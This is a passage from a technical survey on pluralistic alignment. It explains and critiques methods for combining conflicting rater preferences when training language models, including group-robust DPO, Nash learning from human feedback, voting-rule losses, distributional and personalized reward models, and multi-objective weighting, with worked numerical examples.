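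Averaged over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and ordered more pairs correctly for the worst-served country than ordinary IPO. It also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. It did this by giving more weight to the two countries on which the model was least accurate before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China, so scarce data wasn't the cause of the low accuracy.

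The experiment leaves out disagreement within each country. If 40% of Nigerians chose one answer and 35% and 25% chose the others, the first would count as the Nigerian answer in every pair. The model only had to learn the most common answer to each question in five countries, which is easier than representing how people within each country disagree.

In separate tests on invented data, the method also beat ordinary DPO and IPO, and versions that corrected only for group size. Its advantage over the size correction was smaller when the groups differed only in size. Ramesh and colleagues say the method offers no significant benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

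### Is the group with the worst loss the worst served?

A group's loss can be high because the model fits its preferences poorly or because its votes are hard to predict. Suppose group B's raters are split 50/50 on every pair, or click at random. No policy can bring their average DPO loss below 0.69. Group A's raters agree with one another 90% of the time, so training could reduce their loss from 0.69 to 0.33. The min–max objective counts only the larger loss, which stays at 0.69 or above however low group A's loss gets. The untrained reference policy is therefore already optimal, and learning from group A's votes cannot improve the objective.

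The actual algorithm would learn something from group A before that group's weight shrank, but group B's weight would keep growing even though training could not lower its loss. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss from its current loss would fix this. Estimating the lowest achievable loss requires several votes from each group on the same pairs, which most datasets lack.

Ramesh and colleagues don't discuss this case, but they acknowledge that the min–max objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They offer a softer version, with a parameter that trades worst-case performance for average performance. With any weight on the average, group A's data would influence the policy again. The developer still wouldn't know whether group B is neglected or merely noisy, and the paper doesn't settle how to choose the parameter.

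### A policy that no rival beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop both the groups and the single score. They train a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. The policy π then plays a game against a rival policy π′. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and π's payoff is the chance that a rater prefers its response:

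$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Because the game is the same for both players, the best policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. Game theorists call this solution a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF).

The difference from RLHF is clearest when majorities form a cycle. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one, so no set of scores fits all three majorities. A policy that always gave a would lose to one that always gave c. The equilibrium gives each response one third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

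The mixture also changes gradually when the population does. Munos and colleagues describe three types of rater, each with one firm preference and no opinion on the other two pairs. Their combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The Borda scores are 0.505, 0.495 and 0.500, so a model trained by RLHF with a negligible KL penalty would always give the first response, and a shift of a few percent in the population would make it always give the second.

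The preference model predicts each matchup separately, so its ideal predictions don't depend on which other responses developers included. Exact duplicates don't affect the equilibrium either, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can, no matter how similar they are.

### Why NLHF loses as little value as possible

NLHF also meets the lower limit on distortion, the factor by which a method can fall short of the best average value. The reason takes only a few lines. Let κ, the reliability of raters' choices, be 5, and suppose a rater values the best response at u and some other response at v, both between 0 and 1. Then for every u and v,

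$$\sigma\big(5(u - v)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\ge\; 0.493\,u - 1.25\,v$$

We can now average over all raters, with the other response drawn from the policy. The left side becomes the best response's vote share against the policy minus one half, which can't be positive because no rival beats the policy. So 0.493 times the best response's average value is at most 1.25 times the policy's, which means the best response's average value is at most about 2.5 times the policy's. Gölz and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee a smaller ratio when each rater makes one comparison. RLHF doesn't have this guarantee, because the response with the highest Borda score can lose to the best response head to head.

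With a KL penalty, the guarantee still holds in comparison with policies that stay at least as close to the reference policy.

### It still follows a 51% majority

The distortion guarantee applies to the average over everyone, not to any particular group. When one response beats each alternative by majority vote, the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives that response every time. In the 51/49 example, it always gives the warm response, even though 49 raters rank that response last.

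A KL penalty softens this. Holliday and colleagues write the best policy as

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{m_y(\pi)/(2\tau)}$$

where $m_y(\pi)$ is the average margin by which y wins against the policy's own responses, counting losses as negative. If all three responses start equally likely, the 51/49 votes give the warm response a probability of 0.47 at τ = 0.1, compared with 0.17 under IPO. At τ = 0.008, the value in Munos and colleagues' reported experiments, it rises to 0.78.

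With only two responses, this formula gives the same policy as IPO. For the 60/40 split, that policy produces the warm response 40% of the time at τ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at τ = 0.008. NLHF mixes responses when majorities contradict one another, which is a different situation from a clear majority facing a large minority.

### Training toward the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, doesn't train against every possible rival. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The policy writes one response, the blend writes another, and the preference model's verdict serves as the reward. For a policy that can set every probability separately, they prove that after T steps the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most

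$$\frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

At τ = 0.008, this bound falls below 1 only after about 125,000 steps, so it says little about runs of ordinary length.

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version beat their RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. A version trained only against the starting model won 14.8%, so the choice of opponent mattered a great deal. They caution that they didn't tune the methods carefully, and that RLHF and NLHF used different learned preference models. They present the experiment as showing that NLHF works in practice, not as proof that it is better. Because the experiment used a single judge, it also couldn't test how NLHF treats people who disagree.

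### When more support lowers a response's chances

Under DPO, moving a response up a rater's ranking never makes it less likely. Voting theorists call this property monotonicity, and NLHF can violate it.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a. Without a KL penalty, NLHF produces each response one third of the time. Now suppose 10% of raters move a from just below b to just above it, so 70% prefer a to b. The probability of a falls to one quarter, and the probability of c rises to one half. This happens because a rival policy would choose a more often now that it is stronger against b, and c beats a.

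Holliday and colleagues prove that a large enough KL penalty, τ, rules this out. The threshold is 1/8 when raters submit full rankings and 3/8 for arbitrary sets of preferences. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their experiments, far below both thresholds. In the CoVal rankings, at τ = 0.01, a response's probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when one rater ranked it higher.

Such cases are rare. At τ = 0.01, they appeared in about 5% of the rankings in which a single rater could change a probability by at least one percentage point, and at τ = 0.1 none appeared. Like DPO, NLHF can also respond in the wrong direction when a new rater joins, and no value of τ prevents that.

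Training order is a bigger practical problem. DPO reaches the same final policy whichever group's rankings come first, because each round multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on the votes. NLHF's factor also depends on the policy, so the result depends on where each round starts. In one CoVal example, Holliday and colleagues split the raters in two and trained on each half in turn at τ = 0.01. One order gave nearly all the probability to one response, and the reverse order gave nearly all of it to another.

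At that setting, at least 18–21% of the CoVal cases could be split so that order shifted the probabilities by one percentage point or more. The median shift in those cases was at least 35 percentage points. A developer who collects feedback from one country this year and another next year could therefore favor one country over the other by accident.

Holliday and colleagues also trained real models with Nash-MD. The results usually matched the theory, with some large exceptions. When raters strongly supported a response that the model almost never wrote, training sometimes raised the probability of a response the model already wrote more often instead, and changing the settings didn't fix this.

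### Losses that imitate other voting rules

Developers can also keep a single reward model and change how its loss counts votes. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses meant to reproduce two classical voting rules: Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head majority wins, and the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes.

Their Soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is

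$$L = \sigma(-\Delta/T)$$

where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and T sets how sharp the curve is. With T = 0.1, a pair in the right order by one point costs almost 0 and a pair in the wrong order by one point costs almost 1, so the total is close to a count of contradicted votes. The Bradley–Terry loss instead keeps growing as a wrong gap widens. In the 51/49 example, the ranking warm, blunt, joke contradicts 98 of the 300 votes, and blunt, joke, warm contradicts 102. Soft Kemeny would therefore put the warm response first, where the Bradley–Terry loss puts the blunt one first.

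A bounded loss can also be worse for a minority. For the 60/40 split, the average Soft Kemeny loss is 0.6 − 0.2σ(Δ/T), which keeps falling as the reward gap Δ widens, so no finite gap is optimal. A policy trained on that reward moves toward always giving the majority's choice, as it does under KTO with equal weights.

The Copeland version has weaker theoretical support. An and colleagues prove that it ranks a single pair in isolation the way the majority does, but so does the Bradley–Terry loss. Their other theorem recovers Copeland's count from the scores of an already trained reward model, which doesn't show that training finds the Copeland winner. When the Soft Copeland loss has a very steep curve and a negligible penalty on large gaps, it is −1 for each vote the model gets right and +1 for each it gets wrong. Minimizing that total means contradicting as few votes as possible, which is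 the Kemeny rule again.

An and colleagues tested the losses on invented preferences over five to nine alternatives, giving each alternative one adjustable score. Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley–Terry loss did. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable but was unreliable near ties. An and colleagues did not test a language model, and they leave the effects of limited data and policy training for later work.

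### Who sets the balance

Under all of these rules, the developer makes the main choice, which is how to count raters' votes, without asking the raters. The developer makes part of that choice through technical settings, where it is easy to overlook.

| Method | What the rule balances | Who or what sets the balance | Are group labels necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | The average rewards of the groups, whatever their size | The developer, through the number of groups and the zero point of each reward model | No, but the data must link each rater's choices |
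| Group-robust DPO and IPO | How accurately the model learns each group's preferences | The developer, by naming the groups; the losses then set the weights | Yes, in training and in use |
| NLHF | Head-to-head majorities among everyone who votes | The mix of raters, together with τ and the reference policy | No |
| Differential Voting | Individual votes, with the aim of following a chosen voting rule | The developer, through the loss | No |

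## Can a system keep several groups' preferences separate?

Developers can settle conflicts between raters during training with a rule, such as helping the worst-off group. A system can instead keep the raters' preferences separate, so that a developer or user can decide later which to follow. Such methods work well when researchers build disagreement into the data, but there is much less evidence that they help with real raters.

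Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three goals for such a system. In the 60/40 example of the panicked speaker, the goals look like this:

- **Overton pluralism** covers the range of views that people support. The model offers both reassurance and blunt advice. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions the public considers acceptable.)
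- **Steerable pluralism** follows a stated perspective. Someone who asks for bluntness gets the blunt response.
- **Distributional pluralism** matches a population's shares. Over many conversations, the model gives the warm response 60% of the time.

If the 100 raters used the model themselves, a steerable model could satisfy all of them. A model that picked responses at random in a 60/40 ratio would satisfy 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 on average, while one that always gave the warm response would satisfy 60. Matching the groups' shares is more useful for predicting survey results or writing varied stories than for advising individuals.

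### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that reward models rank responses by Borda score, also proposed a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. If a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

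where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. In the other version, the model spreads probability over a fixed list of scores.

This formula gives a 60/40 split whenever the gap between the means is about a quarter of the combined spread in the denominator. A gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 gives the same split as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10, so comparing one pair of responses can't show how much raters disagree. Comparisons with other responses help, because a response that some raters rank above nearly everything and others rank below nearly everything needs a wide spread.

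Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Without giving the model labels for which criterion applied to each pair, they measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the scores reflected the conflict between the criteria.

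The spread can also make training more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The second version of the method, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, did so on 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, versus 68% for the ordinary model.

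The conflict in this experiment was between two sets of instructions, not between groups of people. The method also treats the scores of two responses as independent, so it can show that raters disagree about both the warm and the blunt response, but not whether the people who like one dislike the other.

### Inferring a rater's type

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a rater's earlier choices to predict later ones:

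1. An encoder, which is a small network, reads several choices by one rater and summarizes them as a probability distribution over a list of numbers, z.
2. The reward model reads a response together with a z drawn from that distribution and gives a score.
3. Training adjusts both networks so that the scores predict the rater's choices. A KL penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a fixed starting distribution.

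The dataset must show which choices came from the same person, but it doesn't need names or group labels. A new user would answer two to eight questions, and the reward model would then use the z inferred from the answers. In tests with simulated robots, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

Comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores, so the scores for one type of rater might range from 0 to 50 and those for another from 0 to 1. The first type would then dominate the training of a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the predicted chance that the response beats other responses, which is always between 0 and 1. This in effect gives each type of rater its own Borda scores.

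Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assume that each rater has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whatever lies closer to it. The ideal point of rater i is a weighted average of K prototypes that all raters share:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is a prototype and $w_{ik}$ is its weight for that rater. Suppose the blunt response is at 0 on a line, the warm one at 1 and a compromise at 0.5, with a prototype at each end. A rater whose weight on the warm prototype is 0.9 prefers the warm response. A rater whose weight on it is 0.7 prefers the compromise, because that rater's ideal point is at 0.7, which is 0.2 from the compromise and 0.3 from the warm response. For a new rater, the software has to learn only the weights.

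The table shows how often each reward model predicted the preferred option.

| Method and data | One shared set of preferences | Several types or prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Variational, two simulated raters (Llama-2-7B) | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Variational, four simulated raters (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| PAL, images with color filters added to create disagreement | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| PAL, people's choices between Reddit summaries | 59.3% | 59.7% |

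The gains are large where researchers created the disagreement. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which all their simulated raters agreed, so with two raters a single score could not beat chance. On real choices between summaries, PAL gained almost nothing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the raters followed strict instructions and kept their jobs only if they agreed with the researchers often enough. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show that other raters would differ in ways PAL could learn.

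PAL also needs enough choices from each person. In simulations with too few, predictions were less accurate with several prototypes than with one. Poddar and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots, but in their language experiments they trained only the reward model.

### Reward models that split like the raters

Most preference data don't record who made each choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the share of raters who preferred each response. They train a set of reward models, called an ensemble, and give each model a weight so that the weights add up to 1. For any two responses, let $\hat p$ be the total weight of the models that prefer the first, and $p^*$ the share of raters who do. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

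$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

on average over prompts and pairs of responses.

In the earlier 51/49 example, the raters hold only two rankings. An ensemble of two models, one for each ranking, weighted 0.51 and 0.49, matches every vote share exactly. The best single ranking has an average squared error of 0.16.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on the accuracy required, not the number of raters. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, so they build the ensemble one model at a time. They train each new model on the errors left by the existing ones, then recalculate all the weights.

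The experiments used ensembles of up to eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B, and four datasets with about 4 to 10 judgments per pair. The judgments came from human raters in three datasets and from models in the fourth. In many cases, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model that names a winner for every pair, and the gains leveled off at around six.

This benchmark is fairly easy to beat. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can already match a 60/40 split because it predicts probabilities. Halpern and colleagues compare rankings because a policy trained on a reward model mostly follows that model's ranking, but they didn't train any policies. To check that the reward models differed, they had each one rank 100 sampled responses to the same prompt.

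Matching every pairwise vote also doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices. Consider two populations:

- Half rank the responses warm, compromise, blunt, and half rank them blunt, compromise, warm.
- Half rank them compromise, warm, blunt, and half rank them blunt, warm, compromise.

Both populations split 50/50 on every pair, but nobody in the first ranks the compromise first, while half of the second do. An ensemble calibrated to these pairwise votes could represent either population, so sampling from the ensemble's policies might produce the compromise half the time or never.

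### Making the tradeoff a setting

A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other available policy would make one group better off without making another worse off. Suppose that in the earlier example, group A, which wants warmth, and group B, which wants bluntness, both value the compromise at 0.7.

| Policy | Value to group A | Value to group B | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 1 | 0 | Yes |
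| Always the compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Always blunt | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Warm or blunt, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | No, because both groups prefer the compromise |

If the compromise were worth only 0.3 to each group, the coin toss would be on the frontier and the compromise would not. The frontier rules out wasteful policies but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to choose.

Multi-objective DPO, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced, trains a separate policy for each point a developer wants. To balance helpfulness and safety, developers first train a safety reward model, $r_s$. They then train the policy on helpfulness comparisons with the loss

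$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta\, h_\theta(y_w, y_l) - (1-w)\big(r_s(y_w) - r_s(y_l)\big)}{w}\right)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the gap in log-ratios from IPO's loss and w is the weight on helpfulness. At the optimum, βh equals w times the helpfulness gap plus 1 − w times the safety gap. Suppose one response is 2 points more helpful and 1 point less safe than another. At w = 0.5 the combined gap is 0.5, in favor of the more helpful response. At w = 0.25 it is −0.25, and training favors the safer one.

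In safety tests, this method matched or beat reinforcement learning on the same weighted rewards. It took 4.0 hours of processor time per policy instead of 13.8. Automated judges did all the scoring. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that adding up weighted qualities may not describe what people want.

Rewarded soups avoid training a new policy for every setting. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters:

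$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

Changing λ gives a new policy with no further training. Averaging the parameters of two networks normally produces a useless one, but averaging works here because both networks stay close to their shared starting point.

For news summaries, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy, the averaged policies were slightly further from the ideal than policies trained separately for each weighting, but for Reddit summaries they were slightly closer. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated safety tests, multi-objective DPO consistently beat an average of two DPO-trained policies.

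In these experiments the weights apply to qualities, not to groups of people, so a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness doesn't give any group 60% of the say. Weighting groups would take another step, for example training a separate reward model on each group's choices and weighting the models' scores. Each group's influence would then depend on the scale of its model's scores as well as its weight, since doubling all of group B's scores would have the same effect as doubling its weight.

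### Differences in strength

Two raters can prefer the same response and care about it to different degrees. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model this by replacing DPO's fixed β with a distribution of values that the software learns during training:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A higher β represents a more decisive rater, but β is always positive, so the model can only represent raters who all lean the same way. Under this model, the 60/40 split would come from 100 people who all lean toward the warm response, many of them weakly. That is wrong if 40 of them firmly want blunt advice. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures differences in the strength of preferences but not in their direction.

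They tested two shapes for the distribution, log-normal and gamma. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred a Pythia-2.8B model's response after preference training to the same model's response before it.

| Training data | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

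The gamma version did best on the two datasets designed to capture varied values and worst on the third. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 54.9% on Anthropic's data, well below DPO's 71.6%. The log-normal version was the safer choice, since it did at least as well as DPO in all six tests.

### What researchers have tested

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available by mid-October 2026. They counted a study only if it had one of the three goals and checked the results against real people's views. Of 70 works, 29 qualified. The table has 38 entries because some of the 29 appear more than once.

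| Goal | A whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a range of views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Following a stated perspective | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Matching a population's shares | 3 | 10 | 5 |

No qualifying study tested whether a model covers the views held within a particular country or subgroup. A model might therefore present several opinions on a topic but omit one common among older women, for example, and none of these tests would detect it. The counts are based on strict criteria that exclude some related work.

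A model can also match the preferences of a whole population while getting the groups within it wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose an answer. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50%.

### Stereotypes, small groups and echo chambers

A model that knows only the name of a user's group may respond with a caricature of that group. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, because any difference the model shows between them is then invented. Group labels may also help little, because Ali and colleagues found mostly small average differences between groups. A model can learn from a person's own choices without using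 a label, but the user types it infers may not correspond to real communities, even if they predict choices well.

Small groups supply little data. If 17 members of a group judge a pair and split 60/40, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani suggest pooling, which combines a small group's data with evidence from everyone else. This makes the estimate of the group's preferences more stable, but it pulls that estimate toward the majority and can hide an unusual view.

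Developers can also collect more data where it is most needed. Ding and colleagues prove that spending a labeling budget to maximize average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the same budget could meet every group's minimum. In theory, developers can fix this by giving the groups suitable weights.

Personalization could also create echo chambers. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small so that users choose among a few broad viewpoints instead of getting one tailored to them. But a small ensemble can easily miss a small group, because ignoring that group adds little error. If 5% of raters dissent on every pair and the ensemble ignores them, the squared error is only 0.05², or 0.0025. Showing users several views counters echo chambers more directly, provided the small group's view is among them.

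### When everyone has to share one answer

Separate policies don't help when a health agency needs one public notice, or when a developer needs one rule about which requests to refuse. Someone still has to combine the preferences, and the weights they choose affect the result. For example, if every viewpoint counts equally, splitting one viewpoint into two near-copies doubles its influence. Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching a population, giving each view equal visibility and protecting the worst-served group require different weights, and they ask developers to state which goal they are pursuing.

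Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the weights after training is fairer and more transparent, because engineers no longer fix the tradeoff in advance. People can also see the options before they argue about the weights, and sometimes they will find that they don't need to agree on an exact weight. If both groups value the compromise at 0.7, it has the highest weighted value when group A's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. If both value it at 0.3, the warm response has the highest weighted value when group A's weight is above one half, and the blunt response does when it is below.
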